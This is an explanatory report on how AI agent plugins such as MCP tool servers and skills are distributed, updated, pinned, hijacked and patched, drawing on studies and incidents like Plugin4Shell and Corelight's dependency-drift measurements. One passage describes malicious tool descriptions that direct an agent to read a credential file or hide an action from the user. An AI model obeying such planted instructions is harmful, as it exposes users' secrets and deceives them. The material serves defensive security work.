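# Updates, vetting and hijacking of agent plugins: evidence from extension stores and package registries

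## What agent plugins are and how they reach a computer

An agent plugin is a third-party add-on that gives an AI agent new abilities. An agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, querying a database or sending an email, and uses each result to choose the next action. The host application runs the agent and loads its plugins. Hosts include coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and chat programs such as Claude Desktop.

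Many plugins run on the user's computer with the user's access to files and accounts, even though strangers wrote them. Whoever controls a plugin's next release can put code on the machine of anyone who installs it. Web browsers, code editors and open-source package registries faced this problem years earlier, so they have a much longer record of updates, checks, takeovers and removals than agent plugins, which date from 2023.

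### Tool servers, skills and packaged plugins

A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced this standard in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). With MCP, each application and each tool implements the standard once.

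*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model uses a server's tools. The host connects to the server, requests a list of its tools, and passes their names and descriptions to the model. When the user makes a request, the model picks a tool and fills in its arguments. The host forwards the call to the server, which runs the matching function and sends back the result. The server can be local, running on the user's computer, or remote, running on someone else's machine and reached over the internet.

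A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Its central file, SKILL.md, starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The agent loads a skill when the description seems to fit the request. Li and colleagues print a sample skill described as extracting text and tables from PDF files. Its instructions are to run a bundled script whenever the user wants a PDF processed. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

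A *packaged plugin* bundles such parts. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* defines a Claude Code plugin as a self-contained directory of components, such as skills, tool servers and hooks (commands that the host runs automatically at set moments). Installing one plugin can add all of these, and Anthropic says Claude Code also installs any other plugins that the first one lists as dependencies.

Giving plugins local access was a design choice, since ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran entirely on their providers' servers. Each could perform only the operations listed in its manifest, and OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it. Li and colleagues compare later systems with ChatGPT plugins and note that MCP dropped the mandatory review and allowed servers to run locally, while skills replaced the typed list of operations with free text. Each step made plugins easier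 to write and more capable. ChatGPT plugins had attracted few users or developers, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

### From a registry entry to a running process

The path from a listing to a running program is short. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* includes a sample entry for an imaginary email server. The entry gives:

- a name, `io.github.username/email-integration-mcp`
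- a pointer to a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code
- an exact version, 1.0.0
- a transport, `stdio`, which means that host and server exchange messages directly on the same computer

The registry listing contains no program code. The registry checks that the description file in the npm package contains the same server name as the listing, so that nobody can list someone else's package as their own. This check does not examine what the code does.

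To use the server, the user tells a host how to start it. The Model Context Protocol guide to local servers shows the procedure for Claude Desktop, using a server that manages files. The user opens a configuration file and adds a command, `npx`, with its arguments. npx is a launcher: it downloads a package if needed and runs it in one step. Adapted to the email server, the line amounts to this:

`npx -y @username/email-integration-mcp`

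The `-y` confirms the installation in advance. The line omits the registry entry's version number, "1.0.0", so npx and npm determine which release runs. Another field in this plain text file can hold secrets that the server needs, such as the API key in the guide's example for a web-search server. The user restarts Claude Desktop, which runs the command then and at every later launch. The email server then runs as an ordinary process on the computer.

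That process has the permissions of the user's account. The guide warns that it can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The guide's configuration lists two folders, Desktop and Downloads, but the list is an argument to the server's program. The launch command does not block access to other folders, so the limit holds only if the server's code enforces it.

The server can read stored credentials for the same reason. Besides the password or key that the user gives it, it can usually find SSH keys, cloud credentials and the login tokens of command-line tools in a developer's home directory. Because the user has already logged in to the services these open, a thief who copies them may need no password. Operating systems guard some secrets separately, such as those in the Mac keychain, but many developer tools keep theirs in ordinary files. The server can also open network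 connections. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) includes "network position" in what the code inherits. A process on an office laptop, for example, can contact internal systems that an outsider cannot.

Hosts ask for approval; Claude Desktop, for example, requests the user's consent before each of the model's file operations. But the prompt controls only which calls the host forwards to the server. A malicious server can act without receiving a call, because its code starts running when the host starts. Claude Code has a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces, but it covers only the shell commands that the agent issues. Tool servers and hooks run "unconstrained on the host", in Anthropic's words, unless the user runs all of Claude Code inside a sandbox.

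### The layers of distribution

Between a plugin's author and its user stand several kinds of catalogue, which differ in what they store and in what their operators check.

**The official MCP Registry** holds descriptions of servers and pointers to them. Its maintainers announced it as a preview on the Model Context Protocol blog in September 2025, and by August 2026 it listed more than 21,000 servers. They intend it mainly for other catalogues, which copy its entries and add ratings or curation. They advise hosts to read those catalogues instead of the registry. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers verify who owns a name and can remove malicious entries by hand, but leave code scanning to package registries and downstream marketplaces.

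**Package registries**, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, hold the code itself. They distributed ordinary software long before agents existed, and they handle a tool server like any other package.

**Third-party MCP marketplaces** are where people browse for plugins. Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries from six of them in 2025 and found that fewer than half were valid projects. The rest included placeholders and inactive copies. This is discouraging because the official registry relies partly on these marketplaces for security checks, and a site that lists empty projects has probably not reviewed the code of the others.

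**Skill markets** store and serve the skill folders. ClawHub, the market for the open-source agent OpenClaw, also carries plugins. Attackers used ClawHub to spread malicious skills in early 2026. It now automatically audits each release and gives it a status, from "Pass" to "Malicious". OpenClaw's *Security Audits* calls the results strong signals but "not a guarantee".

**Plugin marketplaces for coding agents** distribute packaged plugins. A Claude Code marketplace can be just a catalogue file in a code repository, which its owner updates by pushing a change. Anthropic runs an official marketplace and a community one, and anyone can start another. According to Anthropic's documentation, as summarised in Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, Anthropic curates the official catalogue, screens community plugins automatically, and ties each community plugin to one exact saved state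 of its code. Cursor internally reviews every submission to its own marketplace.

**Editor extension stores** distribute add-ons for code editors, many of which now run agents. Microsoft's VS Code uses the Visual Studio Marketplace, while Cursor and Google's Antigravity use a separate store, Open VSX. JetBrains' *Update, disable, and uninstall* shows this for one widely used extension.

A single plugin can pass through several layers. A packaged plugin from a reviewed marketplace may contain a tool server that starts through npx, which fetches the server's code from npm. The reviewer saw the line that names the package, but unless that line also fixes the version, the code that npx fetches can change after the review.

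### Versions and bad releases

A *dependency* is a package that another package needs in order to work. Most software has many, and each may have dependencies of its own, so a small plugin can bring in code from dozens of authors.

A *floating version* accepts newer releases automatically. The user asks for "the email server", or for "version 1 or anything compatible", and a program picks the release. A *pin* is an instruction to use one exact version. Pinning a plugin does not pin its dependencies, which may still float. A *lock file* pins the dependencies too, by listing the exact version of every package a program depends on. It usually includes a hash for each package, which is a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. If anyone alters a package, its hash no longer matches and the installer can refuse it.

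A *vulnerability* is an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit. A *malicious release* is a version that somebody deliberately published with harmful behaviour. A user with a vulnerable copy wants the next version immediately, but a user whose plugin an attacker has just taken over wants to avoid it. Floating helps in the first case and pinning in the second, but users can't know in advance which case will arise.

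### Comparison with older add-ons

Google runs the strictest of the older systems. It automatically reviews all Chrome extensions, and its *Check on your review status* says that some, especially those requesting sensitive permissions, also get a manual review. Reviewers must verify that an extension needs each permission it requests, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*.

Microsoft scans every VS Code extension and every update for malware and test-runs extensions in an isolated machine. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, an installed extension can still do whatever VS Code can do, including reading files and starting programs. Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues (2024) examined 52,880 of these extensions in *Developers Are Victims Too*. They found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% and traced much of the danger to the lack of a permission system. Since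 June 2026, VS Code has also waited two hours before automatically installing a new version, which GitHub (2026) describes as a safety buffer.

| | Browser extensions (Chrome) | VS Code extensions | npm or PyPI packages | Agent plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Automated for all, manual for some; covers updates | Automated malware scan of every release | No routine human review; registries run their own scans | Varies: Cursor reviews every submission, ClawHub runs automated audits, the MCP Registry leaves code to others |
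| Automatic updates | Yes | Yes, after a two-hour delay | No background updates; a fresh install may bring a newer version | Varies: Claude Code updates plugins from most official marketplaces by default and leaves others to the user |
| Permission limits | Extensions must request permissions | None beyond those of VS Code itself | None by default | Hosts can restrict the agent's tool calls; a local server's own code has the user's access |
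| Isolation | Browser sandbox | None: extensions run outside the editor's sandbox | None by default | Varies: Claude Code runs local servers unsandboxed; some services run skills in a sandbox |
| Remote disabling | Yes: Chrome disables malware on all devices, for good | Yes: VS Code uninstalls extensions on a block list | No: removal stops new downloads only | No common mechanism; removing an MCP Registry entry leaves installed copies alone |

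A local tool server is thus installed without a store's approval, like an npm or PyPI package, and runs with the broad access of a VS Code extension. It also lacks the block list that lets Microsoft recall bad extensions.

Some lessons from extension stores should apply directly to agent plugins. Stores have to check each update as well as the first upload, as Google and Microsoft now accept. Someone also needs the power to act on copies already installed, because scanning before publication misses some malware. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the company had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110.

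Declared permissions may be the most valuable feature for agent plugins to adopt from earlier extension systems, and the hardest to add late. They let a reviewer compare what the code does with what it declares. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a host can confine a skill to a sandbox, but nobody can judge whether the confinement is adequate if the skill never had to state what it needs. Edirimannage and colleagues expect that repairing VS Code's design would take a complete rebuild, since existing extensions rely on the freedom they have. Requiring declared permissions would break fewer agent plugins, because they are newer.

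Other lessons will apply only partly, because agents differ from browsers and editors in two ways. The first is that agents also follow written instructions. A skill's text and a tool server's description of each tool go into the same text that the model reads for guidance. Kraishan's catalogue of threats includes tool descriptions that direct the model to read a credential file before acting, or to hide an action from the user. Such a plugin need not contain harmful code, since the agent does the harm with its own legitimate tools, so an antivirus engine that looks for known malware can detect little. ClawHub's audits do examine a skill's instructions and check whether they fit its stated purpose, which is harder than matching a file against a list.

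The second difference is that agents call tools without a person watching each call. Browser extensions also run unattended, but their code fixes what they do, whereas an agent chooses tools and arguments as it works. The per-action approval in the Claude Desktop guide is one setting among several. In VS Code's Autopilot mode, which GitHub (2026) introduced as a preview in the spring, agents approve their own actions and continue until the task is complete. Even where approval prompts remain, people who click "approve" repeatedly pay less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic gives this "approval fatigue" as a reason for building its sandbox.

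## How an installed plugin gets new code

A plugin can run different code from one week to the next even if its user changes nothing. New code arrives by five routes, which differ in who chooses the code and whether the user is told about it.

| Route | Who decides what runs | When | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher chooses packages at start-up | The publishers of the server and of its dependencies | At the first start, or whenever the configuration asks for the latest version | None |
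| A launcher rebuilds a cached environment | The same publishers | At the first start after the cache is gone | None |
| A marketplace updates its plugins | The plugin's publisher and the marketplace's owner, if the user or an administrator has left updates on | In Claude Code, soon after a session starts | A message after the download |
| The host fetches a plugin's Git repository again | The repository's owner, unless the catalogue fixes one commit | At an install or update | The same message, if the update was automatic |
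| A remote service changes | The service's operator | At any time | None that the protocol requires |

### Launchers and their caches

A launch command with no version, like the email server's `npx` line, may reuse a cached copy at startup instead of fetching the newest release. According to Astral's *Tools* documentation, uvx, Astral's equivalent of npx for Python packages, fetches the latest version the first time it runs a tool. After that, it reuses the cached copy until the user requests another version or the cache is cleared or refreshed.

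A user who names no version therefore runs whatever was newest on some earlier day, which may lack a later fix. For example, the reference Git server, which lets an agent work on a code repository, has a setting that confines it to one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that a flaw let the server operate outside that repository until a release on 28 October 2026. Anyone whose cache held an older copy still had the flaw, and their configuration line looked the same as everyone else's.

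The cache holds the server and all its dependencies in a folder called an environment. Astral treats this folder as disposable. If it disappears, uvx builds a new one at the next start, choosing versions again wherever the configuration leaves a choice. Someone who clears the cache to free disk space can therefore update their email server, probably without knowing it.

Installing the tool with `uv tool install` avoids these rebuilds. The environment then stays until the user upgrades or uninstalls the tool, though its contents still depend on which package versions were available in the registry on the day of installation.

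### One server in three configurations

An imaginary Python version of the email server, `email-server`, depends directly on the MCP software development kit (SDK) and on an encryption library, which in turn depends on a small helper package. The author's package file accepts any recent version of each.

The first configuration uses the command `uvx email-server`, with no version. The second pins the version with `uvx email-server@1.0.0`, the form Astral's *Using tools* gives for an exact version. In the third, the user installs version 1.0.0 once from a lock file that lists a hash for every package, and the host starts the installed program directly.

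| Package | No version | Pinned version | Pinned version and hash-checked lock file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email-server` | Can change | Fixed | Fixed |
| MCP SDK | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Encryption library | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Helper package | Can change | Can change | Fixed |

Suppose an attacker publishes a malicious release of the helper package on Wednesday, and the user clears the cache on Thursday. At the next start, the first two configurations download the malicious release. The pin on `email-server` doesn't prevent this, because the attacker didn't change that package. The third configuration never checks for newer packages, and even reinstalling from the same lock file would restore the old helper version.

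Attackers reach tool servers this way. In 2025 they published malicious versions of 18 npm packages, including the widely used debug and chalk. The hijacked packages were indirect dependencies of the official MCP SDK for TypeScript, according to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*.

Common advice on pinning a package's version overlooks the other packages it loads, which can still change. Chi, in *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, recommends writing `npx -y package@1.4.2`, saying a pinned version "cannot be silently swapped underneath", but this is true only of the named package.

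A lock file in the server's repository doesn't help either, because uvx installs dependencies from the looser list that the package declares. The author may therefore test one set of packages while users run another.

uv, the program behind uvx, offers a simpler option between the second and third configurations. Its `UV_EXCLUDE_NEWER` setting makes it ignore releases published after a given date. The developer Simon Willison uses it in automated jobs and moves the date forward when he wants newer packages. The setting covers indirect dependencies as well as the server, and it works with an ordinary uvx command. Unlike a lock file, it doesn't give the user a list of hashes to check against.

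### What Corelight measured

James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, measured this drift on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). AI coding assistants on the workstation started their tool servers through uvx, and every configuration entry named an exact release or commit. Over five weeks, one of these servers ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, even though its configuration and its own version number stayed the same.

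Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version. They included the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP SDK. In one week, these servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall and the system that collects its security logs.

The cause was cache rebuilding. In one week the assistant started one server 162 times, and most starts reused a stored environment. But the cache held 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one every two days.

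Ordinary release schedules are enough to cause drift this fast. If each of 69 packages had a new release every three months on average, about a third of them would change within five weeks, and two builds made two days apart would differ about four times in five. The builds would differ this often mainly because there are so many packages, so a server with five dependencies would change far less often.

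A hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours, so a user whose environment rebuilds every two days has more chances to install one than a user who installs once. Lagermann's figures measure this exposure, not the number of attacks, and most of the new versions were presumably routine improvements.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation downloads dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build of an image (a ready-made package of a program and everything it needs). A server that fetches packages only at installation stays the same until somebody reinstalls it, so fewer than 23 may change the way the workstation's server did. The sample is also small, and Corelight didn't draw it at random. Lagermann says that every administrator he has talked to had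 at least one server with the problem, but he doesn't say how many he has talked to.

Corelight also tested a remedy by freezing five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a hash-checked lock file, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started these servers 457 times, and each server's list of packages always matched the list from installation day. This is expected, since the procedure removes every step that could bring in a new package. It includes turning off update checks because a lock file can't stop a running program from downloading its own updates.

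Freezing can leave a server with outdated packages from the start. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of the 40 were security-sensitive. A lock file records the versions its maintainer chose when last updating it, so if the maintainer neglects it, the user gets outdated packages. Lagermann reviews the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one, but few individual users will do that.

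Lagermann notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that share them. One company that runs an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for this problem, and one vendor is completely repackaging its server.

### How often configurations leave the version open

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of configurations, but only what the files declare. The researchers scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories in September 2026. Of these, 2,660 were setups, meaning they combined at least two kinds of agent component, such as skills and tool servers. The rest were collections of skills.

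Of the 1,063 setups with an MCP configuration, 260 (24.5%) contained at least one package with no fixed version, typically in an npx line like the one for the email server. Those 260 make up 9.8% of all setups.

The count seems reliable for what it covers. The researchers used a second program to check the scanner's findings at fixed commits and a language model to judge disputed cases. They dropped 12 of 272 flagged repositories, for reasons such as the file being a template or test example. One author reviewed the classifications by hand and agreed with 93.3% of the labels across all the rules in the study.

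The other 75.5% includes both setups that pin their servers and setups whose servers run remotely or from the project's own files, where there is no registry version to name. Even a setup that pins every server can drift in the way Corelight found, because pinning a server does not fix the versions of its dependencies. Kapner and colleagues note that fixing those takes a lock file or an equivalent list. They counted only server versions, while Corelight counted where dependencies come from. This is one reason the share Kapner and colleagues found is so much lower than Corelight's 23 out of 35.

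The researchers found repositories through topic labels, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent tools. Private configurations may be better or worse. The researchers also did not run any of the 260 setups, so some may have used the same cached version for months. Public configurations still matter because other people copy them, including any lines that do not specify a version.

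### Marketplace updates

Updates through a marketplace are more visible. Claude Code checks for them after a session starts, with a random delay of up to ten minutes, and downloads new versions in the background. The running session keeps the old code. Anthropic says that after the download the user sees a message suggesting a reload, and that without a reload the new version loads at the next launch.

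Only official marketplaces update by default, but the user can change the setting for each marketplace, and an administrator can turn updates on for a whole organisation. Copilot administrators can similarly install or block particular plugins automatically and restrict developers to approved marketplaces, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). A developer may therefore be running a plugin they had no part in choosing.

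Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that if a plugin declares a version, existing users receive an update only when the publisher changes the version string. The documentation calls this pinning, but the publisher controls the string and can change the code without changing it. Existing users then keep the old code while new users install the changed code, and both see the same version number, such as "1.0.0".

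A *commit* pins a plugin's code more reliably. Git, the system that stores most plugin code, identifies each commit, or saved state of a repository, by a 40-character hash of its contents. When a catalogue entry names a commit, as in Anthropic's community marketplace, users should still get the reviewed code even if the repository's owner later adds other code. An entry that names only the repository lets its owner decide what the next fetch delivers.

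### Plugin4Shell

That protection depends on the host application installing the commit listed in the catalogue. In September 2026, three researchers at AIR Security, a company that sells protection for agent plugins, showed in *Plugin4Shell* that four of the main coding agents requested the reviewed commit from Git but never verified that they had received it. The four were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

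Git looks up such requests by name, and the owner of a repository controls many of the names in it. An owner could therefore make the request return different code. The host would install that code and report a successful installation at the pinned commit. The host can prevent this by comparing the fetched commit with the pin and stopping if they differ, which *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a one-line fix.

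An attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository, either as its original author, as its new owner or through a stolen account. The attack can work even if the marketplace is honest and reviews plugins carefully. AIR Security argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the host interprets the pin. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosting services that forbid the misleading names, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support. It also wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which has a slightly different form of the flaw.

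AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click", but Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that it needs no click only where automatic updates are on. Elsewhere, the substituted code would reach an agent only through an installation or a manual update. The "millions of agents" in AIR Security's headline are agents that had the flaw, not known victims.

The researchers found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared their account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

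| Host application | Vendor's response | State on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic released version 2.1.179 on 16 June and confirmed the fix to the researchers the next day | Fixed |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check in version 0.146.0, which the researchers verified on 12 August | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported, and no matching entry in the public change log | Open |
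| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it is retiring | Will stay open |

Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this one, so users who rely on them to decide when to update had no reason to hurry. OpenAI's change log does mention the check. As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier many companies use to track vulnerabilities. Digital Matters found that GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in its repository.

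Plugin4Shell also complicates the decision to turn off updates. Claude Code's `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` setting stops automatic updates for both plugins and Claude Code itself. A user who chose it in May to keep plugins unchanged would have stayed on a version of Claude Code that couldn't enforce plugin pins. A second setting keeps plugins updating while Claude Code stays on its current version, which was worse in this case. It was safer to turn off updates for individual marketplaces and let Claude Code update.

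### Remote services

With a remote tool server, the user's configuration holds only an address. The operator can replace the program at that address at any time, and the user has no package to pin or lock file to check. According to an analysis that ReversingLabs cites, MCP has no versioning or content hash for tools, and the client keeps no snapshot of what the user approved. A host can request the server's current list of tools, but the list doesn't show whether the code that runs them has changed.

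The new code runs on the operator's machine and cannot directly access the user's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and can influence the model through its tool descriptions and results. Central control helps with security fixes, because once the operator repairs the service, every user gets the fix on their next call.

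## How long security fixes take to reach installed copies

*Patch lag* is the time between the release of a security fix and its running on an installed copy. Suppose someone finds a flaw in the encryption library that the email server depends on. The fix may have to pass through four stages before it protects a user:

| Stage | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The library gets a fixed release | The library's maintainers |
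| Adoption | The email server gets a new release that uses the fixed library | The email server's author |
| Installation | The new release reaches the user's disk | The user or an automatic updater |
| Restart | The old version stops running and the new one starts | The user or the host application |

Patch lag starts when the repair is finished, although the user is also at risk during the repair. Some fixes skip the adoption stage. When the flaw is in the email server's own code, the server has no library fix to adopt. A library fix can also skip this stage if a launcher chooses the dependencies, because the launcher's next rebuild may fetch the fixed library without a new version of the email server.

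A running program normally keeps the code it loaded when it started, so if an agent session stays open for a week, a fix that arrived on the first day has no effect until the session ends or reloads.

### What a median leaves out

Take every copy that has the flaw on the day of the fix, and let V(t) be the share that still run the flawed code t days later. Some of these copies will never update. If n is their share, and W(t) is the share of the other copies still waiting on day t, then:

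V(t) = n + (1 − n) × W(t)

W(t) falls towards zero as people update, but V(t) never falls below n.

Studies often report a median delay instead, usually calculated from only the copies that updated. That median describes W(t) and leaves out n. Suppose 40 of 100 copies update, half of them within 10 days, and the other 60 never do. The median delay is 10 days, but V(10) is 80% and V(365) is at least 60%. The full set of 100 copies has no median delay, because fewer than half ever update.

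### How maintainers adopt fixes

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the adoption of security fixes in Maven, the main package system for Java. It followed 832 publicly listed vulnerabilities from the release of a library's fix to when projects using the library adopted it. Among the 1,677 adoptions that could be dated, the median delay after the fixed release was 85.6 days.

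The delay varied greatly with the use of Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, which proposes dependency changes for a project's maintainers to accept or ignore:

| Dependabot at the time of adoption | Adoptions | Median delay | More than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of use | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

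Dependabot's security updates propose a change only after someone publishes an advisory about the vulnerability, while its version updates propose new releases whatever they contain, including security fixes. The difference matters because most of the delay came before anyone proposed the change. In the most common sequence of events, a proposal appeared a median of 105 days after the vulnerability's public disclosure, and maintainers typically adopted it the same day.

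Few maintainers seem to have been reacting to the vulnerability, since only 12 of the 171 proposals the researchers read mentioned it. Library maintainers released 43% of the fixes without any public reference to a vulnerability. A maintainer who updates only for announced security problems will miss such a fix until the vulnerability is disclosed. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* similarly advises browser administrators not to single out the fixes for flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

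The 100-day gap between the top and bottom rows probably overstates the bot's effect, because the study did not assign the bot at random and maintainers who configure version updates may be more attentive in general. Even with version updates, almost a third of adoptions came more than 90 days late, since a person has to accept the proposal.

The bigger uncertainty is about the projects with no recorded adoption. Hasan and colleagues started from 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library, and could date an adoption in fewer than 4% of them. The rest include projects that never updated and projects whose updates could not be dated. V(90) is about 49% if the undated cases resemble the dated ones, and about 98% if none of the undated projects updated. The medians in the table are consistent with both estimates.

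Delay can also occur before the library releases a fix. Of the 593 vulnerabilities with complete dates, 106 were disclosed before the fixed release, so attackers could read about them before users had a fix to install. Fixed releases for the high-severity flaws in this group typically took about eight weeks.

### Old libraries in new releases

A newly released plugin can still contain an old flaw if it relies on an outdated library. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) measured how often projects pin outdated versions, using a snapshot of Maven from May 2023. A pin counted as stale if a newer compatible version of the library was already available when the project published its release. Of 244,819 projects that directly used one of the 500 most popular libraries, 61% had at least one stale pin. The median stale version was 370 days out of date.

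The researchers then checked whether newer versions would have been safer. They compared the known vulnerabilities before and after each of 46,365 possible upgrades:

- 9.9% would have reduced the number of known vulnerabilities.
- 2.9% would have increased it.
- The remaining 87.2% would have made no difference.

These figures support updating, but they cover only vulnerabilities that people had found and listed. They provide little evidence about malicious releases, which are the main security reason to pin versions.

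An earlier study of npm helps explain why maintainers put off upgrades. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues, 2021) examined 231 releases that contained a security fix. Fixes were rarely released on their own, and up to 86% of the code changes in these releases were unrelated to the fix. Anyone who wants the fix therefore has to accept, and ideally test, the unrelated changes too. The study also traced 1,290 fixes through a network of more than 1.5 million package releases. Projects that had fallen behind needed extra work to catch up, even when the library's maintainers had issued the fix as a small patch.

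The Maven figures don't apply directly to tool servers. Maven projects pin their dependencies by default, while npm projects normally accept compatible newer versions. Guo and colleagues found that 55% of MCP servers were written in JavaScript, and a fresh install of such a server can pick up a patched library without any action by the server's author. The long Maven delays are a better guide to servers whose authors pin every version or bundle the libraries into the release.

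### What automatic updates can and can't do

Browser updates can be installed and running for most users within three weeks. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) measured which browser versions people used each day, using the version numbers that browsers sent with each page request, as recorded in anonymised logs of Google's web servers. Chrome updated itself silently, while Opera users had to reinstall the whole browser. After 21 days, 97% of Chrome users and 85% of Firefox users had the latest minor version, according to Frei's announcement of the study, *New Browser Security Paper* (2009).

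In the notation above, V(21) was about 3% for Chrome and 15% for Firefox. These data are unusually good because they show the versions in use, so they include the wait for a restart. They leave out people still on an older major version, because the researchers compared only minor versions within the same major version. The study is old, and one of its two authors worked for Google.

Chrome extensions also update automatically, but users get a fix only if the developer publishes one. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) studied historical records of the store, which cover July 2020 to February 2023 according to CISPA, the German research centre where Fass works. They found that half of the extensions known to be vulnerable were still in the store, and still vulnerable, two years after disclosure, so even users with the newest version had the flaw.

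Hsu and colleagues also found that a third of extensions used library versions with vulnerabilities, and that 60% had never been updated. The lack of updates may be less serious than it sounds, because about 60% of extensions stay in the store for no more than a year, and many therefore had little time to need one.

VS Code extensions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Edirimannage and colleagues scanned 52,880 of them in 2023 and found packages with known vulnerabilities in 2,620, or 5%. 28 npm packages accounted for all of these cases, so a few widely adopted fixes would have removed most of the problem. The paper gives two different totals for the installations affected, 52 million and 152 million.

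An extension can carry a vulnerable package without running the vulnerable part. The researchers showed that 19 of the more serious flaws were exploitable, but their test used a second, malicious extension that loaded the packages from the first extension's folder. A malicious VS Code extension already has the user's access to files and programs, so it would gain little from exploiting them. The 5% is best read as a sign of poor maintenance, and the share of extensions that an outsider could attack is probably lower.

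### Repairs to tool servers

The best evidence on agent plugins is about repairing vulnerabilities. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. The vulnerabilities came from the US National Vulnerability Database and from the advisories and issue pages of 100 popular GitHub projects. About half let an attacker run commands on the machine.

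Maintainers had changed the code in response to 41 of the 53 reports, replied to nine others without repairing the flaw, and not responded to the remaining three. Repairs took an average of 37.3 days from the first public report. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. The average repair time has the same weakness as a median of completed updates, since it leaves out unrepaired flaws.

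Repairs were also fairly large, averaging 204 changed lines across three files, and four of the 41 repaired servers were still exploitable. One difficult case was Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. An attacker could make it fetch pages from the private network it ran on. A contributor added a filter for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the filter had the same gaps as the project it came from. A copy promptly updated to that release would have looked fully patched but remained exposed.

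Shi and colleagues measured time only up to the code change, but users of a package registry don't get a fix until the maintainer publishes a release. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) describes a server flaw that became public on 28 April 2026 and affected every published version. The maintainers had put a fix in the project's main branch but had not released it, so even users who asked for the latest version got the flawed code.

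When a flaw is in shared code, each server that uses the code must adopt the fix before it can reach installed copies. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) checked 24 MCP-related vulnerabilities and traced five of them to software development kits. One in the TypeScript kit let a malicious web page contact a tool server running on the visitor's own computer over HTTP. Fixing the kit did not change the copies already bundled into other people's servers.

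Users also have to keep updating. He et al. describe two critical flaws in the reference Git server that version 2025.12.17 fixed. One of them let the server work outside its assigned repository. Rulestack reported another flaw with the same effect, which was not fixed until a release on 28 October 2026. Anyone who stayed pinned to the December version would have missed the October fix.

### Abandoned and archived servers

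If a plugin's author has left, adoption never happens, and V(t) stays at 100% until users remove, replace or repair the plugin themselves.

Abandonment is hard to measure in such a young system. Guo and colleagues examined 8,060 MCP servers and found that 40.9% had received an update in the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. They collected their data between July and September 2025, less than a year after Anthropic introduced MCP, so a repository that had been inactive for over a year was older than the protocol. The paper does not explain this. The marketplaces may have listed some older projects by mistake, or the dates may be wrong, so the 21.9% figure is not a reliable measure of how many tool servers have been abandoned. Inactivity also doesn't prove that a server has a flaw, since a small server may work for months without needing a change.

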